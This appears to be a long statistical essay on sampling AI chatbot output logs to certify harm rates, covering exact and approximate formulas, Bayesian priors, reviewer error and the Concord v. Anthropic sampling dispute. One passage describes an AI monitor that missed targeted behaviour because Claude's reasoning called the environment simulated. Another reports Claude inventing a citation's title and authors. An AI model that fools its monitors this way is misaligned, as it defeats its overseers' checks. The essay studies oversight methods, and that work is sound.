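Reading a fixed percentage of the log is the right rule if the limit is a fixed number of harmful outputs. By the reasoning behind the election formula, reviewers who read a share f of the log miss all K harmful outputs with a probability of about (1 − f)^K, whatever the size of the log. For a false-pass risk of 5%, the share to read is about 1 − 0.05^(1/K), which is 25.9% for K = 10. For K = 1 it is exactly 95%, because the chance of missing a single harmful output is the share of the log that nobody reads.

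| Outputs in the log | To rule out a 1% harm rate | To rule out 10 or more harmful outputs | To rule out even one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 258 | 258 | 950 |
| 10,000 | 294 | 2,588 | 9,500 |
| 1,000,000 | 299 | about 258,900 | 950,000 |

A limit of ten harmful outputs is the same as a 1% limit on the harm rate in a log of 1,000 outputs, but it is a thousand times stricter than the 1% limit in a log of a million.

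Rivest criticizes election rules that require a 1% sample because, by the Rule of Three, such a sample is adequate only for detecting about 300 or more corrupted items. That may be fine in a large election, but a small county may have fewer than 300 precincts.

Financial auditors meet the same problem when their limit is an amount of money. In monetary-unit sampling, each dollar is an item the auditor might select. The New Zealand standard exempts this method from its statement about population size. The sample grows with the total value unless the amount of error the auditor considers material grows in proportion. A fixed limit of $100,000 is 1% of $10 million but 0.1% of $100 million.

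### Severe harms on a large log

For severe harms, the count is often what matters, because each harmful output may have reached a different person. A small rate can conceal a large count. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations on Claude.ai, estimated how often they had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. At the rate it found, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. A certificate that fewer than 0.1% of one day's conversations were of this kind would be true, and most readers would probably find it reassuring. (The study counted potential as well as actual distortion, and actual cases were rarer.)

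OpenAI's estimates for ChatGPT have the same feature. About 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm, which is 1.2 million of roughly 800 million people according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. The figure measures how many users may be in distress, not how many received a harmful answer. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* gives this low prevalence as the reason the company does not rely on measurements of real usage alone but also tests its models on conversations chosen to be difficult. Such tests can expose failures that a random sample would probably miss, but they cannot certify the harm rate of a log, because the conversations are not a random sample of it.

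A company could set a very small tolerable rate for severe harms. Suppose it has a million outputs and wants to certify that fewer than 10 are severely harmful, so the tolerable rate is 1 in 100,000. A calculation that ignores the log's size gives a sample of about 299,600 outputs. The exact sample size is about 258,900, so accounting for the log's size saves more than 40,000 readings. If the limit is a single harmful output, ignoring the log's size gives a sample of about three million, three times the size of the log.

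In a log of 100 million outputs, the same tolerable rate of 1 in 100,000 would allow up to 999 harmful ones. Reviewers would have to read about 299,100 outputs, or 0.3% of the log, and the log's size would again make almost no difference to that number. The size matters when multiplying it by the tolerable rate gives a small number of harmful outputs, so a low rate alone is not enough.

### Binomial and Poisson approximations

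Two common approximations leave out the size of the log. The binomial distribution, which assumes sampling with replacement, gives a probability of (1 − p)^n that a sample contains no harmful outputs. The Poisson distribution uses only the expected number of harmful outputs in the sample, np, and gives e^(−np). The Rule of Three comes from setting np = 3 in the Poisson formula, because e^(−3) is just under 5%.

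The table below gives the probability that a log passes with no harmful outputs in the sample.

| Log | Harmful outputs in it | Sample | Hypergeometric (exact) | Binomial | Poisson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 299 | 4.95% | 4.95% | 5.03% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 294 | 4.98% | 5.21% | 5.29% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 258 | 4.98% | 7.48% | 7.58% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 2,588 | 5.00% | 7.51% | 7.52% |
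| 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 14 | 4.40% | 4.40% | 6.08% |

The binomial is accurate when the sample is a small part of the log. The Poisson is accurate only if the harm rate is also low, so it fails in the last row. Both approximations are poor in the fourth row, even though harm is very rare, because the sample is a quarter of the log. The (1 − f)^K formula for counts is a better shortcut in that case, giving 0.7412^10, or 5.00%.

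For a clean sample, both approximations always overstate the false-pass risk. The binomial overstates it because it assumes sampling with replacement, as in the earlier example of a log of 20 outputs. The Poisson overstates it further because e^(−p) is larger than 1 − p. An auditor who uses either one will read more outputs than necessary, but the certificate will be at least as strong as promised. The next section covers a dispute in which litigants also treated a log as unlimited.

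The binomial can also overstate the risks of plans that allow harmful outputs. For the plan of reading 615 outputs from the log of 10,000 and allowing two harmful ones, it gives a false-pass risk of 5.5% instead of the exact 5.0%. If the log has 10 harmful outputs, it gives the same plan a false-fail risk of 2.5% instead of 2.0%.

*Bounding distributional errors via density ratios* (Dümbgen, Samworth and Wellner, 2019) proves that, when a sample of n outputs is no more than about half of a log of N, the exact probability of any result is at most 1/(1 − (n − 1)/N) times the binomial one. For 294 outputs from 10,000, that factor is 1.03. If the binomial gives a risk of 5%, the exact risk is therefore at most 5.15%, whatever the acceptance number. The exact probability can also be far lower than the binomial one. The paper also shows that a binomial probability is at most 1/(1 − p) times the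 Poisson one, a factor of 1.01 at a 1% harm rate.

The exact sample size can be too small if the same output can be drawn more than once. If a program picks 294 outputs at random and allows repeats, about four of the picks will be repeats on average, and the false-pass risk will be the binomial 5.21%.

### Testing the 5% rule

Textbooks usually advise ignoring the finite-population correction if the sample is less than 5% of the population. OpenStax's *Finite Population Correction Factor* recommends the correction above 5%, while notes from the University of Auckland use a threshold of 10%.

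Both thresholds work reasonably well for a 1% limit. An auditor who ignores the size of the log always reads 299 outputs. For a log of 10,000, where the exact sample is 2.9% of the log, that is 5 more than necessary. It is 15 more for a log of 3,000 (9.5%) and 41 more for a log of 1,000 (26%). The certificate is still sound, and the company may not mind the extra reading. A buyer who checks the certificate needs to be more careful. If the company correctly read 258 outputs from a log of 1,000, a buyer using the binomial would calculate a risk of 7.5% and might wrongly reject the certificate.

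For a zero-acceptance plan with 95% confidence, an auditor can apply the 5% rule before calculating a sample size. The size of the log multiplied by the tolerable rate gives the number of harmful outputs in a log exactly at that rate. If this number is at least 59, the required sample is less than 5% of the log. The log must therefore contain at least 5,900 outputs for a tolerable rate of 1%, and at least 59,000 for a rate of 0.1%.

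This is also why a threshold based on population size alone can mislead. *Sampling in Compliance Tests* advises auditors to treat any population of more than 5,000 items as infinite. That advice is sound for the paper's tolerable rate of 5%, because such a population would have more than 250 deviations at the limit. An AI log of 5,000 outputs with a limit of 0.1% would have only five harmful outputs at the limit. Reviewers would have to read 2,253 outputs, or 2,995 if they treated the log as infinite.

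## What can be said when nobody knows how many outputs are harmful?

The hypergeometric formula gives the probability of each possible sample when K, the number of harmful outputs in the log, is known. An auditor instead knows the sample and wants to find K.

The sampling plans described so far avoid this difficulty by setting K to the number of harmful outputs at the limit, which is 100 in the running example. That is enough for a yes-or-no certificate, but a buyer may want to know how many harmful outputs the log could contain, and a court may want an estimate of the rate.

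### Testing every possible K

Suppose reviewers read 294 outputs from the log of 10,000 and find none harmful. K could still be anything from 0 to 9,706, but most of those values would make a clean sample very unlikely. For each value, the auditor calculates the probability that a log with that many harmful outputs would produce a sample at least as clean as this one, and rules the value out if that probability is 5% or less.

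| Harmful outputs in the log | Chance of a clean sample of 294 | Ruled out? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74.2% | No |
| 50 | 22.4% | No |
| 99 | 5.13% | No |
| 100 | 4.98% | Yes |
| 200 | 0.24% | Yes |

The chance falls steadily as K rises, so the values not ruled out are every whole number from 0 to 99, and 99 is the upper bound. The auditor can say with 95% confidence that the log contains at most 99 harmful outputs, a harm rate of at most 0.99%.

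This works whatever K is. The bound is too low only if the sample had so few harmful outputs that the auditor wrongly ruled out the true K. By construction, a log with that K produces such a sample at most 5% of the time.

If the sample contains one harmful output, a sample "at least as clean" has zero or one harmful outputs. The probability of drawing such a sample is 5.06% if the log contains 158 harmful outputs and 4.93% if it contains 159, so the upper bound is 158. If the sample contains two harmful outputs, the upper bound is 210.

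| Harmful outputs found in 294 | Simple estimate of K | Upper bound on K | Upper bound on the harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 99 | 0.99% |
| 1 | 34 | 158 | 1.58% |
| 2 | 68 | 210 | 2.10% |

The simple estimate multiplies the harmful share of the sample by 10,000. The upper bound is far above it in every row, because a sample this small can by chance contain a much lower share of harmful outputs than the full log.

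A certificate and an upper bound come from the same calculation. If reviewers read 294 outputs and allow none to be harmful, the log passes exactly when the upper bound on its number of harmful outputs is below 100. The same is true if they read 464 and allow one. But the bound is more informative than a pass, because it is lower when reviewers find fewer harmful outputs. If the plan allows one harmful output in 464 and reviewers find none, the upper bound is 62, and the company can publish an upper bound of 0.62% instead of just "below 1%."

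The upper bound is also useful when the sample fails the test. One harmful output in a sample of 294 is too many to certify a 1% limit, but it still supports the claim that K, the number of harmful outputs in the log, is at most 158. GAO's auditors can similarly fall back on a looser limit. A company that commits in advance to publishing the upper bound, whatever it turns out to be, has in effect announced a limit for every possible result.

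After a clean sample, no method with 95% confidence can give an upper bound below 99 harmful outputs. A log with 99 harmful outputs produces a clean sample 5.13% of the time, so a method that gave a bound of 98 would be wrong about that log more often than the 5% that 95% confidence allows.

### Shorter two-sided intervals

Someone who suspects that a log is bad also needs a lower bound. The usual approach splits the 5% risk equally, allowing 2.5% for a range that is too low and 2.5% for one that is too high. With two harmful outputs in a sample of 294, this gives a range for K of 9 to 240.

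*Optimal and fast confidence intervals for hypergeometric successes* (Bartroff, Lorden and Wang, 2022) gives a method that produces shorter ranges on average. For each K, the method finds the smallest set of sample results with a total probability of at least 95%. It starts with the most likely number of harmful outputs in the sample and keeps adding the more likely of the two neighboring numbers. For K = 100 and a sample of 294, the set is zero to six. The method then shifts some sets slightly so that the final ranges have no gaps. The range for an observed x is every K whose set includes x.

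The total size of the ranges equals the total size of the sets, because both count the pairs of K and x in which x belongs to the set for K. If every set is as small as possible, the total size of the ranges is too, so the ranges are short on average.

In the running example, however, there is almost nothing to gain.

| Harmful outputs found in 294 | Equal split of the risk | Bartroff and colleagues' method |
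|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 122 | 0 to 127 |
| 1 | 1 to 185 | 2 to 181 |
| 2 | 9 to 240 | 13 to 247 |

The new range is shorter than the old one only in the second row. The method minimizes an average that gives equal weight to every result from 0 to 294 harmful outputs, while an auditor with a fairly clean log will see only the lowest few. The new lower bounds are better, which would help someone trying to prove that a log contains harm. For a company that wants to show harm is rare, the one-sided bound of 99 is better than both 122 and 127, because it applies the whole 5% error allowance to the upper bound.

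### Guessing K to plan a sample

An auditor can plan a certificate without guessing K, by using the limit in place of K. To plan an estimate, the auditor has to guess the true harm rate before deciding how much to read, because the margin of error depends on it. Statisticians call this guess a planning value. The earlier plan to estimate a harm rate to within half a percentage point by reading about 1,320 outputs assumed a rate of about 1%.

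An auditor can choose a sample size without knowing how many outputs are harmful. *Shortest Fixed-Width Confidence Intervals for a Bounded Parameter* (Bartroff and Chakraborty, 2025) describes an algorithm called Push for intervals whose width is fixed in advance, for example in a regulation. If Push finds no interval of that width for a given sample size and confidence level, then no such interval exists among those whose endpoints rise steadily with the number of harmful outputs found. The auditor could therefore keep increasing the planned sample size until Push succeeds.

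The drawback is that the sample must then be large enough for any K, including a log in which half the outputs are harmful. In that worst case, estimating the rate to within half a percentage point takes about 7,900 of the 10,000 outputs by the usual normal approximation, six times as many as before. Few companies would review that many outputs to avoid guessing K, and in a log of hundreds of millions of outputs, the required sample size can depend almost entirely on the guess.

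### Concord v. Anthropic

In October 2023, Concord Music Group and other music publishers sued Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, over its use of song lyrics in training and in Claude's answers. By 2025 the two sides were arguing about a log of Claude prompts and outputs that ran from September 22, 2023 to March 22, 2024. (According to the publishers in a *Joint Discovery Dispute Statement* (2025), Anthropic said that it had preserved nothing earlier.)

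Searching the whole log was difficult and expensive. In *Order Resolving Discovery Disputes* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen told Anthropic to produce a "statistically significant" sample instead, and barred it from arguing later that the sample did not represent the log. The sides could not agree on a sample size.

In *Declaration of Olivia Chen in Support of Anthropic's Sampling Proposal*, Chen (2025), a data scientist at Anthropic, put the log at hundreds of millions of records and proposed a random sample of 1 million. Chen noted that statisticians apply "statistical significance" to the result of a test, not to a sample, and took the court to mean a sample large enough to estimate a rate accurately. The rate in question was how often users asked Claude for song lyrics, not how often Claude supplied lyrics, let alone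 the publishers' lyrics.

The sample size comes from this formula, in which p is the assumed rate and E is the margin of error as a fraction of p:

n = Z²(1 − p)/(E²p)

Z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The formula comes from setting the usual margin of error for a large log, Z × √(p(1 − p)/n), equal to E × p and solving for n.

With an assumed rate of 0.006% and a margin of 25%, the formula gives 1,024,365 records, which is where Anthropic's 1 million comes from. At that margin, an estimate of 0.006% would have a range of 0.0045% to 0.0075%. In Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Joint Discovery Submission Regarding Dispute as to Sampling Protocol* (2025), the publishers accepted the 0.006% for the sake of argument but wanted a 5% margin and asked for 24.5 million records.

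For a 5% margin, the formula gives about 25.6 million, slightly more than the 24.5 million the publishers wanted. The finite-population correction probably explains the difference. It would do so if the log had between 540 and 590 million records, which fits Chen's description. This is only an inference, because the exact number of records is under seal.

For rare events, the formula gives a relative margin of about 1.96 divided by the square root of the expected number of events in the sample. Each of the three sample sizes in the case therefore corresponds to an expected number of lyric requests.

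| Sample | Records | Lyric requests expected at 0.006% | Relative margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's proposal | 1 million | 60 | 25% |
| The court's order | 5 million | 300 | 11.3% |
| The publishers' proposal | 24.5 million | 1,470 | 5% |

The publishers rightly objected that a single assumed rate could not cover all the kinds of prompts and outputs at issue. They also argued that a larger sample would take in rarer occurrences, and gave the example of an Anthropic founder using Claude to look for the publishers' lyrics. But sampling is a poor way to find one particular record. If the log has about 570 million records, even a sample of 24.5 million has only about a 4% chance of including it.

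Anthropic was right that a small share of a very large log can be enough. It also pointed out that the publishers had alleged that "literally millions" of records contained the word "lyric," which is hard to reconcile with treating lyric requests as extremely rare. Two million records would be more than 0.2% of a log with fewer than a billion, over thirty times the assumed rate of 0.006%. A record can contain the word without being a request for lyrics, but the difference is large enough to cast doubt on the assumed rate, which was Anthropic's own guess.

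At the hearing, the publishers' expert accepted margins from 5% to 25%, and Chen accepted 10% to 50%. The judge chose 5 million records and a margin of about 11.3% (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions*, 2025). Since only the 5 million is a round number, the judge presumably chose the number of records first and then calculated the margin.

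The judge also struck the paragraph of Chen's declaration that defended the 25% margin as widely accepted. Anthropic's lawyers had used Claude to format a citation in it, and Claude's output gave a real article a made-up title and authors. The judge wrote that the error undermined the declaration's credibility and was a factor in the decision.

### What the 5 million records can show

Half of the court's sample was drawn at random from the 27 days up to the lawsuit and half from the 156 days after it, so it is not a simple random sample of the log. If traffic was the same every day, a record from before the lawsuit was almost six times as likely to be drawn as a later one. Estimating the rate for the whole log therefore requires weighting each half's rate by the number of records in its period.

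Weighting makes the estimate less precise. With equal daily traffic and the same rate in both periods, the margin for the whole log is about 13.8% instead of 11.3%. If Claude's traffic was growing, the margin is closer to 16%. But the two sides also get a separate estimate for each period, with a margin of about 16%, so they can compare Claude's use before and after the lawsuit.

The 11.3% margin also depends on the guessed rate of 0.006%. The table below gives the margin for a simple random sample of 5 million at other rates.

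| True rate of lyric requests | Expected number in 5 million records | Relative margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 3,000 | 3.6% |
| 0.006% | 300 | 11.3% |
| 0.0006% | 30 | 35.8% |
| 0.00006% | 3 | 113% |

If the guess was ten times too high, the margin is 35.8%, worse than the 25% that the publishers rejected. Restoring it to 11.3% would take 50 million records. If the guess was ten times too low, Anthropic produced far more records than necessary.

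In the last row, the formula gives a range extending below zero, which is impossible. Testing every possible K still works there. If the sample contains three requests, the 95% range is about 0.6 to 8.8 per 5 million records.

A wrong guess does not invalidate the final estimate, because the analyst calculates the actual range from the number of requests in the sample. The guess affects only whether that range is narrow enough to be useful. A small pilot sample could easily have checked it. A pilot of 100,000 records would contain about six requests if the rate were 0.006%, and about 60 if it were ten times higher. Chen gave the lack of a pilot sample as a reason for assuming a rate.

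The same table applies to events rarer than the one in the formula. If one lyric request in ten led Claude to reproduce lyrics from the 499 songs in the lawsuit, the sample would contain about 30 such outputs. The margin for the rate of these outputs, the rate that mattered most to the publishers, would be about 36%.

No rate from the sample appears to be public. Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) relies on the publishers' own tests to prove copying. Claude gave exact or nearly exact lyrics for all 499 songs when asked directly in those tests. The publishers argue that this establishes infringement as a matter of law. That argument depends on examples, and a rate would add little to it. The summary-judgment hearing was set for October 21, 2026, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic I*.

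The rate could matter more in another dispute in the case, over how well Claude's safeguards against reproducing lyrics worked. Some of the lyric requests in the log came from the publishers' own investigators. According to Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Joint Discovery Dispute Statement Regarding the Court's October 12, 2025 Order* (2025), the court told the publishers to disclose how many of their prompts were in the sample and how many of those had produced lyrics. Because only about 300 requests were expected, a few dozen from the investigators could change the rate noticeably.

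Anthropic had also searched the whole log for keywords near the titles or lyrics of the songs and found about 15,000 prompts and outputs. These were not a random sample, so the publishers rightly objected to drawing conclusions about the safeguards from them.

### Putting a probability on K

To calculate the probability that a particular log is below the limit, an auditor needs a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible K before anyone reads the sample. The auditor then applies Bayes' rule, multiplying each probability by the chance that a log with that K would produce the observed sample and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

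The simplest prior treats every K from 0 to 10,000 as equally likely. After a clean sample of 294, the weight on each K is then proportional to C(10,000 − K, 294), the number of clean samples that such a log allows. These weights add up to C(10,001, 295), so

Probability that all 10,000 outputs are harmless = C(10,000, 294) ÷ C(10,001, 295) = 295/10,001, or 2.9%

In general, the probability is (n + 1)/(N + 1). To raise it to 95%, reviewers would have to read 9,500 outputs, the same number needed to rule out a single harmful output with 95% confidence.

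With this prior, the probability that the log has 100 or more harmful outputs is 4.9%, close to the false-pass risk of 4.98%. The two are close because, by the same sum, 4.9% is also the chance of a clean sample of 295 from 10,001 outputs of which 100 are harmful. "95% confidence" can be read as a 95% probability that the log is below the limit only by someone who holds this prior, though the similar figures may lead others to read it that way. The prior is a strange one. Before the sample, it gives a 99% chance that the log is at or above the 1% limit and about an even chance that most of the outputs are harmful, which few people would believe of a commercial chatbot.

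The table below shows what other priors make of the same clean sample.

| Belief before the sample | No harmful outputs: before | After | 100 or more: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every K is equally likely | 0.01% | 2.9% | 99% | 4.9% |
| 50% that K is 0, the rest spread evenly | 50% | 99.7% | 50% | 0.02% |
| 50% that K is 0, the rest in proportion to 1/K | 50% | 73.5% | 24% | 0.1% |
| Each output has a 1% chance of being harmful, independently of the others | 0% | 0% | 51% | 40% |

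The chance that the log has no harmful outputs is 2.9% in the first row and 99.7% in the second. The second figure is so high because, under that prior, a log with any harmful outputs probably has thousands of them, and a sample of 294 would almost certainly include at least one. That prior gives only about a 0.5% chance to there being 1 to 99 harmful outputs, the range many people would consider most likely. The third prior makes small numbers more likely, and the chance of no harmful outputs falls to 73.5%.

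If a company announced a 99.7% probability that its log contained no harmful outputs, that figure would therefore mostly reflect its choice of prior. Under the first three priors, the log's harm rate is probably below the 1% limit, but under the fourth there is a 40% chance that it is not.

### Mood's theorem

In the fourth row, the sample provides no information about the unread outputs. The statistician Alexander Mood proved this in 1943 for factory lots. If each item is defective with the same known probability, independently of the others, then the number of defective items in the sample is independent of the number in the rest of the lot.

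Suppose 10,000 coins are flipped and covered. Uncovering 294 of them at random reveals nothing about the others, because no coin affected any other. The same applies to 10,000 outputs that each had an independent 1% chance of being harmful. The 9,706 unread outputs contain 97 harmful ones on average, whether the sample contained none or twenty. If the sample contained none, the chance that the whole log contains 100 or more falls from 51% to 40%, but only because 294 outputs are now known to be harmless.

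Mood's result also covers other priors. Let p be the average harm rate under the prior and Var(K) the variance of K. The covariance between the number of harmful outputs in the sample and the number in the rest of the log is

n(N − n)/(N(N − 1)) × (Var(K) − Np(1 − p))

If outputs are independent and each is harmful with a known probability p, K has variance Np(1 − p). If K varies more than that from log to log, the covariance is positive, and a clean sample suggests fewer harmful outputs in the rest of the log. If K varies less, the covariance is negative, and a clean sample suggests more. For example, if someone has planted exactly 100 harmful outputs in a log to test the reviewers, and the sample contains none of them, all 100 must be in the rest.

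This is consistent with the exact bound, which needed no assumption about where the harmful outputs came from. Suppose a company produces 1,000 logs of 10,000 outputs, and every output has a 1% chance of being harmful. About 513 of the logs will have 100 or more harmful outputs and should fail. About 52 logs will pass with a clean sample of 294, including 21 of those 513. Only 4% of the bad logs pass, so the guarantee of at most 5% holds. But about 40% of the certificates are false, because nearly all the logs are close to the limit and the sample does little to separate the good ones from the bad.

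The theorem makes the strong assumption that somebody knows the probability. If outputs are independent but the probability is unknown, the sample provides information about the probability, and therefore about the unread outputs. The first prior in the table is an example, because treating every K as equally likely is mathematically the same as treating outputs as independent with an unknown probability that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After a clean sample, the expected number of harmful outputs among the 9,706 unread ones is about 33, instead of 97.

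Harmful outputs in AI logs are also unlikely to be independent, because a faulty update or a badly written instruction to the model can make many outputs harmful at once. The variance of K across logs is therefore probably larger than the formula's Np(1 − p), which makes a sample more informative. A company whose harm rate has been steady for years is closer to Mood's case, and someone who knows that record should rely on it more than on one clean sample.

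Someone who trusts neither the company nor its record can still use the upper bound, which requires no prior. A company that publishes a probability instead should state the prior, n and x, so that a buyer with different beliefs can redo the calculation.

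## What if reviewers mislabel outputs?

The hypergeometric formula gives the right probabilities only if reviewers label every sampled output correctly. In the running example, reviewers read 294 of 10,000 outputs and fail the log if they label any of them harmful. If they miss a fifth of the harmful outputs they read, a log with 100 harmful outputs passes 9.2% of the time instead of 5%. If they wrongly flag one harmless output in a hundred, a log with no harmful outputs fails about 95% of the time.

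A reviewer's sensitivity, s, is the share of harmful outputs that the reviewer flags. The false-positive rate, f, is the share of harmless outputs that the reviewer flags. An auditor who knows both rates can correct for the reviewer's errors, but the rates are meaningful only if there is a correct label for each output.

### Vague definitions, disagreement and mistakes

Suppose a company defines harm as "dangerous medical advice." Perhaps 60 outputs in the log qualify if that means advice that could kill someone, and 140 if it means any wrong dose. The log's harm rate is below the 1% limit only under the first reading. Statistical corrections can't settle which reading is right, so the company has to rewrite the definition, preferably after testing it on outputs from a different log.

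People also disagree about particular outputs even when the definition is clear. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue (2026) studied 1.25 million news comments, most rated by four crowd workers, and counted a comment as toxic if at least half its raters did. Among non-toxic comments without the word "you," a single rater still flagged 6%. At that rate, one person reading 294 harmless outputs would flag about 18.

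One solution is to define an output as harmful if a panel calls it harmful, for example by a vote of at least two of three trained reviewers. K is then a definite number again, and we can define the sensitivity and false-positive rate of a single reviewer or an AI relative to the panel. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) likewise assumes a fixed rule for settling human disagreements before measuring an AI's errors.

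An AI reviewer tends to repeat its mistakes. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of the non-toxic comments without "you" in Yue's data, and 51% of those that contained four or more second-person words. When Haiku labeled a subset of the comments again, its label changed for only 2.4% of them, so a majority vote over several runs would leave most of the mistakes in place. (Haiku did not over-flag "you" in a set of chatbot dialogues, so this particular bias may not affect AI logs.)

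### Missed harms

Veterinarians have a similar problem when they test part of a herd to show that the whole herd is free of a disease. Cameron and Baldock (1998), in *A new probability formula for surveys to substantiate freedom from disease*, objected that most such surveys assumed a perfect test, an infinite population, or both. Their formula combines the hypergeometric distribution with the test's error rates.

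Suppose for now that reviewers never flag a harmless output. If the sample contains x harmful outputs and the reviewer misses each one independently with probability 1 − s, the chance of missing all of them is (1 − s)^x. The auditor multiplies this by the hypergeometric probability of drawing x harmful outputs and adds up the results for every possible x:

Chance of no flags = Σ P(x) × (1 − s)^x

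There is also a shortcut, by the same reasoning as for the election formula. Reviewers catch a particular harmful output only if it is in the sample, which has probability n/N, and they recognize it, which has probability s. The chance that all K escape is therefore about (1 − sn/N)^K. Sergeant (2012), in *Important formulae for surveillance*, solves this for the sample size:

n = (N/s) × (1 − β^(1/K))

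For a sensitivity of 80%, this gives 369 outputs in the running example, and the exact sum gives 368. Dividing the original 294 by 0.8 gives almost the same answer.

| Sensitivity | Outputs to read for a 5% false-pass risk | False-pass risk with only 294 | Upper bound on K after 294 with no flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 294 | 5.0% | 99 |
| 90% | 327 | 6.8% | 111 |
| 80% | 368 | 9.2% | 125 |
| 50% | 589 | 22.7% | 201 |

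The last column tests every possible K, as before, but uses the new formula for the chance of no flags.

A larger sample cannot always make up for harms that reviewers miss. If the log contains one harmful output, a reviewer with 80% sensitivity who reads all 10,000 outputs will miss it 20% of the time. That reviewer therefore cannot rule out a single harmful output with 95% confidence by reading a sample once, however large it is. A second reading would reduce the chance of missing the output to 4%, but only if its mistakes were independent of those in the first.

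The calculation's weakest assumption is that the reviewer's errors are independent. Suppose the reviewer can recognize every harmful output in four out of five bad logs but none in the fifth, perhaps because they are threats in a language the reviewer reads badly. The average sensitivity is 80%, so the formula recommends reading 368 outputs. But the logs with unrecognizable harm always pass, so about 22% of bad logs pass overall, and reading more outputs can't bring that below 20%.

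*Confidently Incorrect* (Klain, 2026) describes an Anthropic incident report in which an AI monitor reviewed more than 140,000 transcripts and missed the behavior it was meant to find. The monitor could read Claude's reasoning, which convinced it that the environment was simulated. It flagged about 1% of Claude's actions when it saw that reasoning, and about 50% when it saw only the actions and their results. Because these misses shared a cause, they were far from independent, and measuring the monitor's sensitivity on other transcripts would not have revealed them.

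Reviewers' sensitivity has to be estimated. The auditor can do this by mixing known harmful outputs into the reviewers' reading without telling them. If they flag 90 of 100, their sensitivity is at least 82.4% with 97.5% confidence. The auditor can then allow 2.5% for overestimating the sensitivity and 2.5% for an unlucky sample, keeping the total false-pass risk at or below 5%. The running example then needs a sample of 438 outputs. This estimate of sensitivity is valid only if the planted outputs are as hard to recognize as the real ones, which is difficult to arrange when nobody knows what the real ones look like. Christensen, Su and Gardner (2004) offer a Bayesian alternative that puts prior distributions on the test's error rates, so its results depend on those priors.

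### False alarms

False alarms make a zero-acceptance certificate nearly impossible to get, but no less trustworthy, since they can only add flags. With a false-positive rate of 5%, the chance that a sample of 294 harmless outputs produces no flags is less than one in a million.

The simplest remedy for false positives is to have a second, more careful reviewer check every flag. In a sample of 368 outputs, a 5% false-positive rate produces only about 18 false alarms, so this adds little work. But the second reviewer may also reject a few correct flags. APHIS, the US agency responsible for animal health, warns that a testing procedure with almost no false positives is less sensitive, and that the sample size must account for this. If the first reviewer catches 80% of harmful outputs and the second confirms 95% of those, the combined sensitivity is 76%, and the required sample rises from 368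 to 387.

Another remedy is to let a log pass with some flags. Ausvet's *FreeCalc*, an online calculator that uses Cameron and Baldock's method, gives a sample size and a cut-point for the number of positive tests. *A new web application for determining sample size in freedom-from-disease testing* (Green, 2024) presents a newer algorithm for the exact calculation. These plans can require reviewers to read many more outputs. If reviewers have a sensitivity of 98% and a false-positive rate of exactly 1%, a plan that samples 1,650 outputs and allows up to 23 flags has around a 5% risk of passing a log with a harm rate at the 1% limit, and around a 5% risk of failing a log with no harmful outputs.

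Such a plan is also dangerous if the auditor overestimates the false-positive rate. If these reviewers actually raised no false alarms, they would flag about 16 outputs from a log with 100 harmful ones, and the log would pass about 97% of the time.

To estimate a harm rate from unchecked flags, the auditor has to subtract the false alarms. Let p be the true harm rate. Reviewers flag a share s of the harmful outputs and a share f of the harmless ones, so

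Flagged rate = sp + f(1 − p) = f + (s − f)p

Solving for p gives

True rate = (flagged rate − f)/(s − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for disease screening. If reviewers catch 98% of harmful outputs and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones, then in a log where 1% of outputs are harmful, they flag 0.98% of the log correctly and 4.95% by mistake, or 5.9% in total. Using the flagged share as the harm rate would overstate it almost sixfold.

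The correction recovers the 1% only if f is right. If the auditor uses 5% and the true false-positive rate on this log is 6%, the corrected estimate is 2.1%. If the true rate is 4%, the estimate falls slightly below zero, so a log exactly at the limit appears to contain no harmful outputs.

### Uncertain error rates for AI judges

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* applies Rogan and Gladen's correction to AI reviewers, and so does *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026). Both estimate s and f from a calibration set, a smaller group of outputs that people have labeled as well as the AI. If the set contains m₁ harmful and m₀ harmless outputs, and the AI has judged n outputs in all, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

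[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + p² × s(1 − s)/m₁] ÷ (s − f)²

where q is the flagged rate. An AI can judge a huge number of outputs, which makes the q term negligible. The s term is also tiny when harm is rare, because it contains p². Almost all the uncertainty then comes from the false-positive rate.

Suppose s is 98%, f is 5% and people have labeled 500 harmless outputs. The 95% margin around a corrected rate of 1% is then about two percentage points, no matter how many outputs the AI reads. Narrowing the margin to half a point requires people to label about 8,300 harmless outputs. Human reviewers working without an AI would need to read only about 1,520 outputs from an unlimited log for the same precision.

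Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when using an AI judge beats human review alone. At a 1% harm rate, it implies that a judge equally accurate on harmful and harmless outputs must label more than 99% of each correctly. Roughly, the judge's false-positive rate has to be lower than the harm rate. On Chatbot Arena, a benchmark in which people choose the better of two answers, none of the seven AI judges they tested did better than human review alone, although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark. Harm rates are a harder case for AI judges than these comparisons, because the method gains most when the true rate is near 50%.

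The certification test in *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) has the same difficulty. It converts the tolerable harm rate into a flagged rate, then lowers that rate to allow for uncertainty in s and f. With a 1% limit and the same AI judge, the converted limit is 5.93%. If the AI judges 10,000 outputs and people have labeled 500 harmless and 50 harmful ones, the allowance is about 1.6 points, so the log passes only if the AI flags less than 4.3% of it. A log with no harmful outputs would usually fail, because this AI flags about 5% of harmless outputs. Giving that log an even chance of passing would take around 1,800 human-labeled harmless outputs, while careful reviewers could certify it by reading 294 outputs.

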